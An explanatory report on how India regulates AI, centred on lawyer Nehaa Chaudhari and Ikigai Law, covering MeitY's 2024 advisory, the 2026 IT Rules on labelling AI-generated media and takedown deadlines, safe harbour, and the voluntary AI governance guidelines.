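# Nehaa Chaudhari and Ikigai Law on AI Regulation in India

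## Nehaa Chaudhari, Ikigai Law and how India makes rules for AI

Nehaa Chaudhari is an Indian technology-policy lawyer and a partner at Ikigai Law, a firm with offices in New Delhi and Bengaluru that advises technology companies, investors and public bodies. The firm regularly comments on the Indian government's plans for artificial intelligence. It also works with the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which is responsible for most of those plans.

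India has no general law on AI. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, 2026) describes a set of AI frameworks and guidelines that operate alongside existing law on cybersecurity and data protection. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that since 2022 the government had swung between leaving AI alone and intervening directly, causing some confusion. Companies therefore need lawyers who can tell them which government documents they have to obey and which they can dispute.

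### Career

Chaudhari graduated in law in 2013 from the National Academy of Legal Studies and Research (NALSAR) in Hyderabad, where she edited the university's intellectual property journal in her final year. According to Legal60's *Ikigai Law to become equity partnership, promotes Nehaa Chaudhari, Aparajita Srivastava*, she then worked in research before entering private practice. She was a programme officer at the Centre for Internet and Society, a non-profit research organisation, from May 2013 to December 2016. She took a master's degree at Harvard Law School in 2016–17, with a placement in the Cyberlaw Clinic of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, where she was also a research assistant to Professor Urs Gasser.

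Chaudhari joined Ikigai Law in November 2017 as its public policy lead, and over the next two years she also held visiting teaching posts at two law universities and a management institute. The firm's founder, Anirudh Rastogi, was its sole owner until June 2020, when it became an equity partnership and Chaudhari became its second equity partner. At the time, the firm had three partners and 20 fee earners. By 2025 it had five partners and more than 40 lawyers.

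She is still a partner at Ikigai Law. The firm's monthly newsletter, *TechTicker Edition 74* (2026), calls her "our Partner" and notes that she co-chaired the ITechLaw India Conference, a meeting of technology lawyers, in January 2026. Her office location is less clear, since the legal directory Chambers gives New Delhi, while the current profile in a competing directory, Legal 500's *Ikigai Law*, gives Bengaluru. An older edition of that profile put every lawyer it named in New Delhi, so she has probably moved. The Chambers entry is weak evidence against a move because its sentence about her office appears word for word in another Chambers profile, which ranks her two bands lower and so belongs to a different edition.

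### Copyright at the Centre for Internet and Society

Her staff profile at the Centre for Internet and Society lists her main interest as limitations and exceptions to copyright, the parts of the law that let people use a work without the owner's permission. She made at least two statements for the centre at the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright.

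The Centre for Internet and Society (2014) published the first, which concerned libraries and archives. The United States had proposed a set of principles, and one question before the committee was whether countries could be left to adopt exceptions on their own. Chaudhari answered that national laws were not enough. Libraries had to negotiate many complicated licences with different rights holders, and publishers could insist on particular platforms. Technical locks on digital files could also stop a library from converting its own master copy to a new format. A right of fair dealing (legal permission to copy for certain purposes) was then worthless in practice. She asked for an international instrument with minimum standards that every country would adopt, and a system for exchanging works across borders.

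At the committee's next session she addressed education, research and people with disabilities. In her written statement, which is on the Centre for Internet and Society's website, she called for open-ended exceptions suited to the digital environment. She also argued that a true balance required treating the rights of users seeking knowledge as equal to those of copyright owners.

She was speaking for an institution, so the two statements are not purely personal. Her case in 2014 was about libraries and classrooms, not machine learning, but it dealt with whether socially useful copying should be allowed under an exception or require a licence. India faced that choice again in December 2025, when the department responsible for copyright policy published a working paper on AI training. The two statements don't show whether she would make the same case for a company that trains a commercial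 model.

### What Ikigai Law does, and for whom

Ikigai Law claims to be the first law firm with a policy practice devoted entirely to technology. Chambers' *Ikigai Law* (2025), a profile whose text the firm supplied, describes how the practice works. Its lawyers follow the government's plans, work out how a plan would affect a client's business, help the client settle on a position, and then present that position to officials. They also help industry associations, whose members often want different things, find a position that all can support. Separate teams handle compliance with existing law, such as a platform's duties to remove content or to give the government access to user data.

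Much of the advocacy goes through public consultations. When MeitY wants to change its rules, it usually publishes a draft and asks for comments. MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026), the notice for one such draft, asked for rule-by-rule comments by email before 14 April. It also promised that the ministry would never disclose a submission to anyone, so that people could write freely. The promise may well produce franker comments, but it also prevents anyone outside the ministry from reading a submission by a company or its lawyers unless the sender publishes it. The firm's newsletters and articles therefore show only the public part of what it tells the government.

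The firm also held a roundtable in Bengaluru in March 2024 on AI law for entrepreneurs. Before the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, it ran three roundtables on inclusive AI with Meta and a symposium on AI agents with Microsoft and others. It publishes explainers, a monthly newsletter and longer documents with partners. It prepared an assessment of India's readiness for AI with UNESCO and MeitY, drawing on consultations with more than 650 participants. It published a handbook on privacy for AI developers jointly with the German development agency GIZ, the Data Security Council of India and NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's association. It also led a two-year project on AI in healthcare with NALSAR and the University of Melbourne, funded by the Australian government.

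The client list in the Chambers profile includes Microsoft, the food-delivery company Swiggy, the payments company Razorpay, the crypto exchange CoinDCX, UNESCO, the government of Tamil Nadu and MeitY itself. According to Chambers, Ikigai Law also advised Peak XV Partners, a venture capital firm, on how AI regulation across South East Asia would affect its investments. Such rules matter to an investor because a licensing scheme or a new compliance duty can change what a start-up is worth.

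The client list affects how to read the firm's commentary. When the firm reports that industry finds a proposal unworkable, "industry" may include its own clients and event partners. NASSCOM, for one, dissented from the copyright working paper, as did the Business Software Alliance, with which the firm organised a panel at the 2026 summit. The ministry is also on the list, which gives the firm a reason to be polite to it. The firm still criticised a MeitY draft in some detail in spring 2026, as the last part of this section describes, though that criticism also suited the platforms. The list does not prove that a client dictated any particular opinion, and readers can check the firm's legal arguments against the statute regardless of who benefits from them.

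Chaudhari's own statements on record are mainly those on copyright, and there is no known signed article or press quotation by her on India's AI rules. Unsigned newsletters and articles give the firm's view, pieces and quotations by colleagues give their own views, and event write-ups mostly report what participants said.

Ikigai Law's *Tech Ticker Edition 75* (2026) lists newspaper appearances by three of the firm's lawyers, Aman Taneja, Rahil Chatterjee and Rutuja Pol, in the month when India's rules on AI-generated media took effect. Chaudhari's listed appearance came a month later, in an Indian Express interview about a possible ban on social media for children in Karnataka. The views expressed at the March 2024 roundtable also need careful attribution. In Ikigai Law's *A Roundtable On AI* (2024), founders complain that a mandatory data protection officer is a heavy cost, and speakers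 call for regulation graded by risk.

### Four kinds of government document

A statute is an Act of Parliament. The main statute for online content is the Information Technology Act, 2000, which is worded generally and leaves the detail to the government.

The government supplies that detail in rules, which a ministry writes under a power that the Act gives it and which bind people as law. Ikigai Law (2026) explained in a newsletter on changes to the rules for online platforms that such rules must stay within the Act and must go before Parliament. MeitY used the power to amend the Information Technology Rules of 2021 (the IT Rules). It notified the amendments on 10 February 2026, and they came into force ten days later. According to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026), they extended platforms' existing duties to "synthetically generated information",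 the rules' term for realistic audio or visual content that someone has made or altered by computer.

An advisory is a notice in which a ministry tells companies what it expects of them. It is not law, needs no consultation and does not go before Parliament. Ministries like advisories because they are quick. The Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported that MeitY issued one in early December 2026, calling on platforms to pass government takedown notices on to affected users, with the action taken and the alleged violation. A month earlier, the government had sent streaming services and news sites an advisory on nine matters, including AI-generated content, according to the Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026). MeitY issued the best-known advisory on AI in March 2024, asking companies to get government approval before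 releasing certain models, and revised it within weeks.

AI guidelines set out a policy for people to follow voluntarily. The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are of this kind, and Roy Chowdhury and Singh describe India's AI governance principles as voluntary in *Nurturing digital adoption with light touch regulation*. However, the "guidelines" in the IT Rules, whose full title is the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, are binding because the IT Act requires intermediaries to observe them. There is no such provision for the AI guidelines.

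### Intermediaries and safe harbour

An intermediary is a service that stores or transmits other people's electronic content, such as a social network or a cloud host. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects it from liability for that content. This protection, called safe harbour, applies only if the intermediary carries out due diligence, meaning the checks and removals set out in the IT Rules.

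Suppose a user posts a defamatory video. The victim can sue the user, and may also sue the platform that carried it. The platform invokes section 79 as a defence, and the court asks whether it met its duties under the rules, for instance by removing the video in time once it had proper notice. The claim against the platform fails if it did; otherwise the platform becomes liable along with the user, as Anand and Rampal (2026) say of infringing content in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*.

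Losing safe harbour therefore takes away a platform's defence but carries no fine or other cost by itself. Someone still has to bring a case and prove it. But a large platform hosts an enormous number of posts it has never reviewed, and it cannot estimate what it would owe if it were held liable for them. The cautious course is to comply, and often to remove more than the law requires.

The government makes use of that caution, as two episodes in Ikigai Law's *TechTicker Issue 73* (2026) illustrate. Around the end of 2025, MeitY sent intermediaries an advisory about obscene and unlawful content. It described the advisory as a reminder of existing duties and warned that platforms that ignored them could lose safe harbour and face prosecution. On 2 January 2026, it sent X a formal notice after reports that people were using the platform's chatbot, Grok, to make sexually explicit images of women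 and children. X had 72 hours, later extended to 7 January, to report on its practices, and the notice again mentioned section 79. X replied that it was complying with the law, but officials were not satisfied and asked for more. Ikigai Law concluded that safe harbour no longer seemed automatic and might come to depend on how actively a platform prevents misuse.

The Grok case is also hard to fit within the definition. Section 79 protects services that carry other people's content, and a picture that X's own model generates at a user's request is not obviously someone else's content.

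Courts have moved in the same direction. In 2026, the Rajasthan High Court held in a case about obscene images of a minor on Instagram that platforms have a "positive and continuing obligation" under the Act and the rules. It also held that delay after a complaint is a failure of due diligence.

### The plan to make advisories binding

A platform that ignores an advisory risks losing safe harbour only if the advisory repeats a duty from the IT Rules, because the risk comes from breaking the rule, and refusing a new request breaks no rule. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* likewise reported that, before 2026, no provision tied safe harbour to compliance with MeitY's directions, and platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence.

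On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed to change this. Draft Rule 3(4) would require intermediaries to comply with the ministry's clarifications, advisories, directions, standard operating procedures and guidelines as part of their due diligence. A platform could then lose its protection for disregarding an advisory, even one whose requirements appear nowhere else in the law.

The ministry called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural", but Ikigai Law disagreed. The firm argued that the Act lets the government prescribe guidelines for intermediaries only if they go before Parliament and stay within the Act. Advisories bypass both conditions, so the draft would give them the force of law without the safeguards that justify letting a ministry make law. The firm also objected that platforms' obligations could change without notice or consultation, and cited the quick revision of the March 2024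 advisory as an example of how unstable such documents can be.

The constitutional half of this argument seems to me the stronger.

Instability is a reason to write advisories more carefully, and the government showed some willingness to do that. After meetings with companies and civil society on 7 April, it was considering reissuing past advisories to keep them within the Act and the rules. Even if they were better drafted, advisories would still not go before Parliament.

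The proposal was still pending in August. A government official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might bring the rule on advisories into force separately from the rest of the draft (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026).

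## Government approval for AI models and the labelling of AI-generated media

MeitY dropped the permission requirement from its March 2024 advisory after two weeks but kept a duty to label AI-generated content. In February 2026, it added a much more detailed version of that duty to the IT Rules.

### The advisory of 1 March 2024

MeitY was already worried about deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of real people. In late December 2023, it sent intermediaries an advisory about deepfakes, telling them to make clear to users what content the law prohibits. In February 2024, a screenshot circulated in which someone had asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, said the answer broke the IT Rules. *MeitY’s advisory on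 deployment of AI models*, a briefing by the law firm JSA, links the March advisory to this row. A general election was also due in April, and the government was stepping up its work against misinformation, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

MeitY addressed the advisory to "intermediaries" and "platforms". The IT Act defines "intermediary" but not "platform", as Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* points out. A company that built its own model and carried nobody else's content could not be sure whether the advisory applied to it.

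MeitY's central demand was that companies get the government's explicit permission before offering an untested or unreliable model to users on the "Indian Internet". They also had to warn users that the output might be wrong, and MeitY suggested a pop-up for this. If their software could produce deepfakes or misinformation, they had to label the output so that people could trace its origin. MeitY also told them not to let AI systems discriminate or threaten the integrity of elections. Each company had 15 days to report what it had done.

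The ministry never defined "unreliable". Every language model sometimes gives wrong answers, so on a literal reading nobody could release a chatbot in India without permission.

Ministers soon tried to narrow the advisory in public remarks. Chandrasekhar wrote on X that it applied only to significant or large platforms and not to start-ups. The senior IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said it was not legally binding. The advisory's text did not change, and it still included a warning of prosecution.

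Lawyers doubted that the ministry had the power to make the demand. In The Economic Times' *Experts can’t find any legal basis for government’s LLM missive*, Ranjana Adhikari of IndusLaw said it was unclear which legal provision MeitY was relying on. Aaron Solomon of Solomon & Co argued that services such as ChatGPT and Gemini are not intermediaries, because they supply content they generate themselves. If he is right, chatbot companies had no safe harbour to lose, so the threat to remove it had no force, but they would also lack that protection when someone sued over a chatbot's answer.

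### What founders and lawyers said at the roundtable

Ikigai Law held its Bengaluru roundtable on 5 March, four days after the advisory came out. The 20 participants included founders, investors, company lawyers and policy advisers. According to Ikigai Law's write-up, everyone agreed that the advisory was a knee-jerk response. Some questioned its legal basis and asked what penalty a company would face for ignoring it.

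The participants did not find the ministers' remarks reassuring either. Lawyers said such statements do little to ease concerns when the original text is ambiguous. Chandrasekhar's exemption for start-ups had also caused new confusion, because India's "unicorns", start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, could technically count as large platforms.

The founders, investors and advisers at the event unsurprisingly disliked a licensing requirement. Their doubts about its legal basis carry more weight, since lawyers who were not involved in the event told The Economic Times much the same. The firm's write-up, which does not name Chaudhari, only goes as far as calling the advisory "widely-criticised".

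### The version of 15 March

On 15 March, MeitY replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and the status report. Companies still had to label synthetic content and tell users that an untested model's output might be unreliable. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* notes that platforms now had to keep out content that was unlawful under any Indian law, whereas the earlier text had referred only to the IT Act and the IT Rules. If a user altered synthetic content, the label now also had to identify that user or their computer.

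Suppose a ten-person start-up wanted to release a chatbot it was still testing. Under the text of 1 March, it first had to decide whether it was a "platform". If so, it had to apply for permission without knowing what standard of reliability the ministry would use. Aakrit Vaish, chief executive of the chatbot company Haptik, asked whether firms would have to submit details of their models, and whether the requirement covered models adapted from someone else's. The start-up could instead rely on Chandrasekhar's post and launch without permission, but a post on a minister's personal account would have been a poor defence if a prosecutor followed the 1 March text.

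Under the 15 March version, the same start-up could launch at once. It had to display a warning that answers might be wrong and state in its terms what users must not do. If the chatbot could also make images or voices, the start-up needed a way to mark them. It no longer had to submit any paperwork to the ministry, but it still had to judge for itself whether its model was "under-tested", a term that JSA found as unclear as before. JSA also found the "consent pop-up" that MeitY recommended odd, because such a pop-up asks users to agree to something, whereas the ministry only wanted companies to inform them.

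Ikigai Law wrote that the revision exempted start-ups, which appears to be a mistake. JSA reports that the 15 March version covers all intermediaries and platforms, whereas the earlier clarification covered only "significant" platforms. The IAPP also found that the revision applied to almost everyone in the Indian AI business. Ikigai Law may have been thinking of Chandrasekhar's post, or may have meant that start-ups no longer needed permission. A start-up that took the statement literally would have overlooked the duties to warn and to label.

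The IAPP's analysis was more favourable to the government than the roundtable had been. It concluded that the revision removed the main worry, over-regulation, and balanced safety and innovation fairly. That is a reasonable view of the final text, but companies had spent two weeks not knowing whether they could release a product. If MeitY's 2026 proposal on binding advisories had been in force then, an intermediary that released a model without permission during those weeks could have lost its safe harbour.

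### The draft labelling rules of October 2025

MeitY used a slower process for synthetic media. On 22 October 2025 it published draft amendments to the IT Rules and invited comments until 6 November. The ministry wanted to stop people from using deepfakes to spread falsehoods, ruin reputations, sway elections or commit fraud, according to its background note, quoted by Tattle (2025), an Indian group that builds tools against online misinformation.

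MeitY's draft covered any content created or altered by computer that seemed authentic or true. A service that let users make such content had to attach a label or a permanent identifier. A video label had to fill at least 10% of the picture, and an audio label had to be heard during the first 10% of the running time. On a standard high-definition screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a label across the full width would have to be at least 108 pixels high. The Election Commission had asked political parties to label AI-generated campaign material on the same scale.

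Social networks with more than five million registered users also had to ask each user before publication whether the content was synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the content if either the answer or the check showed that it was. A network that didn't do this would fail to meet its due diligence obligations and could lose safe harbour.

Ikigai Law's *Tech Ticker Issue 71* (2025) said the definition was so broad that a furniture shop's computer-made picture of a living room might need a "synthetic" label. It also reported critics' objections. Some said the definition could cover Instagram filters and festive videos with added sparkles. Others asked whether chatbots and model developers counted as intermediaries, the question Solomon had raised about the March 2024 advisory, and whether cautious platforms would take down creative work along with the fakes.

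### The final rules of February 2026

MeitY accepted some of this criticism. The final rules exclude routine editing, changes for accessibility and certain good-faith uses from the definition of synthetically generated information (SGI). A user can therefore brighten a photo or remove background noise from a video without adding a label. Sajai Singh, a partner at JSA, welcomed the change because the rules now focus on misleading content rather than everything an algorithm has created or altered.

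The final rules also dropped the 10% label requirement and, according to Singh (2026) in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, require only a "prominent" label. This gives designers more freedom but leaves the meaning of "prominent" open to dispute, and platforms and officials disagreed about it within two months.

The rules require services that let people make synthetic media to use technical measures to stop them from making unlawful content. Ikigai Law lists four prohibited categories: deepfakes of real people, cloned voices used for impersonation, forged documents and intimate images made without consent. Lawful synthetic content must carry a label and, where technically feasible, provenance metadata, which is information embedded in the file about its origin. Services must prevent users from removing the label or the metadata.

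The largest social networks still have to ask users to declare whether their posts are AI-generated, and check the answers. Someone who posts an AI-made video of a street protest on Instagram, for example, has to declare it as synthetic. If the user lies, Instagram is supposed to find out and add the label itself. Catching false declarations is probably the hardest duty in the rules to carry out. Goel (2026) recounts in *The Rising Tide Of Deepfakes In India* that the government itself had told the Delhi High Court, in a case brought by the television editor Rajat Sharma, that deepfakes were difficult to detect and to define in law.

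MeitY also shortened the deadlines for removing content and answering complaints:

| What the platform receives | Earlier deadline | Deadline since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A government or court order to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, intimate images or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| An urgent complaint asking for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
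| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

Ikigai Law wrote in its newsletter on the final rules that a platform could lose its protection if it failed to act on a complaint within three hours. Goel ties the three-hour limit to an authorised takedown direction, which is a much narrower trigger than any user's complaint. But the limit applies to more content than much of the coverage of deepfakes implied. According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, it covers flagged unlawful content in general, whether or not it was made with AI.

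### Speed, over-removal and who should be responsible

Officials argue that 36 hours was too long to wait for a post's removal once it had gone viral. Court cases from 2025 show the kind of harm they have in mind. In one, fake videos showed the cardiologist Naresh Trehan recommending supposed cures. The Delhi High Court gave platforms 36 hours from receiving its order, but removal the next day does not help a patient who has already followed the false advice. In another case, fraudsters used the likeness of the entrepreneur Ankur Warikoo to draw people into stock-tip schemes.

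During five state elections in spring 2026, election and IT officials acted on more than 11,000 social media posts through removals, police cases, clarifications and rebuttals. Platforms had to remove unlawful or AI-generated material within three hours of officials notifying them. Ikigai Law's *TechTicker Issue 77* (2026) suggests that MeitY designed the rules with events like these elections in mind.

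Lawyers at the firm have mostly warned about the risks of removing content this quickly. Aman Taneja told Moneycontrol that the three-hour window risked over-removal and "collateral censorship", in which platforms suppress lawful speech to protect themselves. Rahil Chatterjee told the Indian Express that the deadline would be difficult to put into practice. Digital policy experts cited in the firm's newsletter expect platforms to rely on automated filters that cannot reliably tell a harmful fake from a legitimate post. Google, Meta, the Indian social media company ShareChat and several industry bodies also raised operational concerns. At a meeting with industry on 25 February, MeitY refused to relax the deadlines.

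The rules also strengthen platforms' existing incentive to remove too much. Safe harbour normally depends on a platform not selecting or altering what users post, so MeitY clarified that platforms do not lose this protection by taking down synthetic content under the rules. A platform therefore risks little under the rules if it removes lawful satire. The three-hour deadline is also too short for most platforms to get legal advice, let alone go to court.

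Since 15 November 2025, only officials of at least joint secretary rank can order a takedown, and they must give the legal basis and the exact web addresses in writing. A more senior official reviews the orders every month. These safeguards should reduce bad orders, but the monthly review happens long after the post is removed.

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, objects that the rules place duties on the wrong actors. Ikigai Law's Rutuja Pol made a related criticism in the newspaper Mint, saying that the amendments perpetuate a flaw in how Indian law classifies intermediaries. The term covers cloud hosts and telecom companies as well as social networks, although these differ greatly in how much they know about and control what passes through them.

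The objection is strongest against the duty to verify. The company whose software makes a fake knows that it is synthetic and can mark it when making it, but a social network receives a copy, perhaps after someone has compressed it or stripped out the metadata, and has to guess whether it is synthetic. The rules cover services that offer tools for making synthetic media, but only as intermediaries, and a person who runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer uses no intermediary. The objection is much weaker against the duty to remove, because a fake's maker may be anonymous or abroad, and the network where it is spreading is usually the only one able to stop it quickly.

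Chaudhari's one known article on the subject, an Economic Times piece listed in the firm's October 2025 newsletter, is about the companies that deepfakes target. According to the newsletter's one-line description, she wrote that deepfakes make identity management a critical governance issue for companies and their boards. The description mentions no position on what platforms should be liable for.

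### The proposal for continuous labels

Platforms soon disagreed with MeitY about what a "prominent" label was. YouTube, Instagram and X displayed their labels inconsistently, and the ministry sent them examples of videos it considered non-compliant. On 21 April 2026 it proposed that labels stay visible throughout the content. Viewers who joined a video halfway through or saw only a short extract would then still see the label. Rediff's *AI-Generated Content* (2026) reported that the requirement would apply to text as well as photos, audio and video, though the February definition of SGI covers only audio and visual material.

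MeitY added the proposal to an ongoing consultation on binding advisories and extended the deadline for comments to 7 May. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, complained of "consultation fatigue" because people had to respond to a draft that kept changing. Ikigai Law reported doubts about the feasibility and cost of continuous labelling but took no position itself. The newsletter lists "Nehaa" among the five people who produced it, so Chaudhari probably had a hand in the issue, but it doesn't identify which parts are hers.

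The proposal had no known outcome by late August 2026. On 6 August, Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told the lower house of parliament that platforms had to ensure clear labels and traceable metadata, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). Two weeks later, an official told Hindustan Times that MeitY might bring in the rule on advisories separately, and hinted that the rest of the package, including continuous labels, could take longer.

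## Light-touch guidelines, binding law and state funding

The labelling rules cover only one use of AI. For most others, such as credit scoring and medical diagnosis, the government decided in November 2025 to rely on voluntary guidelines and existing laws. By July 2026, the IT minister and the top official at MeitY were talking about a separate AI law.

### From the subcommittee to the guidelines

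In 2023 the government formed an advisory group on AI under the Principal Scientific Adviser, whose office advises the prime minister and cabinet. MeitY set up a subcommittee on AI governance that November and published its report for comment on 6 January 2025. The subcommittee recommended a body to coordinate AI policy across ministries, a technical secretariat inside MeitY, a database of AI incidents and voluntary industry commitments on transparency. It advised against giving the new bodies statutory powers at that stage, as the Centre for Internet and Society noted in its comments on the report.

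MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 it appointed a drafting committee, chaired by IIT Madras professor Balaraman Ravindran, to review them. The committee's final text, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), lists eleven people who worked on it. Eight had posts or fellowships with government bodies, and the other three were a partner at the law firm Trilegal, a co-founder of the software industry group iSPIRT, and Ravindran. None of the eleven came from Ikigai Law or represented a consumer, labour or digital rights organisation.

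The January draft drew on principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The final version adapted seven principles that a committee of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, had written for the financial sector in August 2025. A newspaper report reproduced by LexisNexis described a shift from minimising risk to promoting innovation with guardrails. It quoted Ravindran saying that the drafting committee avoided the word "regulation" because "we don't want it to be viewed as something that throttles AI adoption".

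### Principles, institutions and existing law

The committee's seven principles, which it called "sutras", are trust as the foundation, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, "understandable by design", and safety, resilience and sustainability. Few people would oppose most of these. "Innovation over restraint" is more contentious because it means regulators should prefer responsible innovation to caution when all else is equal. In practice, that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a product.

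The committee also recommended an AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had already set up, would test systems and draft standards. The committee did not propose giving any of the three bodies the power to fine companies. Enforcement would stay with the existing regulators, so the RBI would deal with a bank's use of AI.

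The committee thought that existing law could handle many of the risks and that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". For example, a person who impersonates someone with a deepfake can already face charges under the IT Act and the criminal code. The committee also found gaps in existing law. It wanted a review of the law that bans tests to find out the sex of a foetus, because people could misuse AI models that read medical scans to do this.

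The committee also asked for changes to the IT Act, whose definition of an intermediary dates from long before chatbots. It thought safe harbour would probably not protect many systems that generate or modify content. That supports Aaron Solomon's argument, made about the March 2024 advisory, that chatbot companies are not intermediaries.

### What a company has to do

The committee asked companies to obey Indian law and to show regulators on request that they do. It also recommended that they adopt voluntary standards, set up a way for people to report harm, publish reports on the risks of their systems and consider technical safeguards such as bias detection. Companies were already legally required to obey the law, and the other recommendations are not binding.

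Suppose a lender uses an AI model to decide on loans, and the model wrongly rejects many applicants from one district. Under the guidelines, the lender should have assessed that risk in a public report, or in a confidential one for the RBI if the details were commercially sensitive. It should also have an accessible complaints channel. If it has neither, the guidelines provide no penalty. A rejected applicant would have to bring a claim under another law, such as consumer protection, and the RBI would have to use its ordinary powers over lenders. The RBI might still respond mildly, since its committee had recommended tolerance for first-time or one-off AI errors.

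The drafting committee hoped that other pressures would make up for the lack of penalties. Companies that adopt voluntary safeguards could get a government endorsement or access to regulatory sandboxes, where they test products with some legal immunity. Competitors and civil society groups could expose companies that break their promises. The committee also favoured basing a company's liability on its role, the level of risk and the care it took, though courts can't apply this graded scheme until it becomes law.

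In December 2025, the government's press office described the guidelines more strongly than this, stating that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). However, no provision in the guidelines prevents a company from deploying such a system. The committee told regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary, which is nearly the opposite of the March 2024 advisory.

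MeitY's pending proposal to make advisories binding also covers guidelines, which could complicate matters for intermediaries. But a platform would find it hard to breach a text that is mostly recommendations.

### What the roundtable proposed

Chaudhari has made no known public statement on voluntary guidelines, a binding AI law or state funding. Ikigai Law has no known submission on the January 2025 report or the final guidelines, although it may have sent one without publishing it. The closest record is the firm's account of its March 2024 roundtable, held 20 months before the guidelines. In it, the firm reports the participants' proposals without endorsing any of them.

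Several speakers asked for a "graded, risk-based and harm-based approach", in which a company's duties depend on how dangerous its product is. Founders complained that companies unlikely to hurt anyone still had to meet obligations designed for riskier ones. Rules based on risk can differ from rules based on harm. A risk-based rule would require the maker of a diagnostic tool to test it before selling it, because a mistake could be serious. Under a purely harm-based rule, the maker may have no duties until a patient has been harmed. This would save small companies money, but patients would bear more of the harm from mistakes.

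Some speakers thought principles were not enough and wanted objective standards, including certifications with a compliance checklist. A small company could show such a certificate to a hospital or bank that cannot test the product itself. A checklist is less useful when the developer keeps changing the model after certification, a problem the account does not mention.

The investors also wanted some regulation, though they opposed prescriptive rules. They said that "baseline certainty" about the rules let them take commercial risks more freely. The guidelines provide only some of that certainty. They make a licensing scheme less likely but leave risk categories, technical standards and liability for later.

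Participants disagreed about a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that would draw up safety parameters and share them with the government. Supporters thought it would increase trust in AI. Others doubted that it would bring practical benefits to companies or the government, and pointed out that its members would have competing interests. For instance, a company that sells a large general-purpose model might want the start-ups that build products with it to be responsible for testing.

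One speaker suggested copying IN-SPACe, an autonomous agency under India's Department of Space that both regulates and promotes the private space industry. An AI version would include people from industry serving limited terms. The account records no objection, but an agency that has to help an industry grow has a reason to go easy on it. Limited terms don't remove that conflict, because it comes from the agency's mandate. The guidelines don't create such an agency, but they give MeitY a similar dual role of promoting AI adoption and guiding AI regulation.

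Other participants preferred to wait, warning that hurried policy could produce fragmented rules. They suggested that the government first improve its ability to assess harm. The drafting committee later took much the same view.

### The case for enforceable duties

The Centre for Internet and Society, where Chaudhari worked until 2016, criticised the subcommittee's January 2025 report for describing companies' responsibilities without giving the people affected any rights or means of redress. It also doubted that companies could apply general principles without more specific instructions, but it did not ask for a single AI law.

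The centre's best argument for risk assessments before deployment is that an incident database records harm only after it has happened. The centre added that public bodies often buy AI systems built by others and may not know enough about them to report problems. The final guidelines keep the database and promise that companies can report incidents without the threat of penalties. That should produce more reports, but it does little to protect the first people a faulty system harms.

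The centre also suggested audits. In its 2024 survey on AI in Indian healthcare, 77% of healthcare institutions and 64% of technology companies said that they audited or evaluated privacy and security measures for data. Many organisations in that sector can evidently afford audits, but a data security audit does not test whether a diagnosis is right, so the figures are weak evidence of what it would cost to check the AI models themselves. The guidelines mention third-party audits only as a way to support voluntary compliance.

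To reduce the risk of industry capturing the new bodies, the centre proposed a cap on the share of industry representatives, full disclosure of experts' affiliations and seats for civil society. Those safeguards would also suit the roundtable's IN-SPACe proposal.

Most of the critics were not asking for a comprehensive AI law at the time. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) drew on 17 interviews with officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, and on wider discussions. None of the industry representatives they spoke to supported a standalone law, and most civil society participants also opposed a comprehensive one for the time being. Amlan Mohanty later joined the committee that drafted the guidelines, so the study and the guidelines are not independent.

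People disagreed about whether self-regulation would work and whether existing law was adequate for AI. One scholar called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits established companies. An activist wanted immediate action on the government's use of AI, including facial recognition, because it was more likely to affect people's legal rights. Industry was also divided. Microsoft had called for new laws on highly capable foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run.

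The light-touch approach works best where a strong regulator already exists. The RBI, for example, did not need an AI law to act on AI risks. In June 2026 it gave banks and other firms it regulates until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of their exposure to cyber risks from the most advanced AI models, according to Nadkarni in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. It also published draft guidance on managing the risks of AI models, including those that banks buy from others.

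Hiring has no regulator comparable to the RBI. The drafting committee listed unfair employment decisions among the risks of AI, but its illustrative map of responsible ministries and regulators leaves out the labour ministry. If a private employer's screening software rejects people unfairly, it is unclear who would investigate. The critics' case for enforceable duties is strongest in areas like hiring, where no regulator is clearly responsible.

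### Officials turn towards a law

On 11 June 2026, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new law specifically for AI because the world had changed so much since the IT Act of 2000. Three weeks later MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, who had written the foreword to the guidelines, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He gave no date, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

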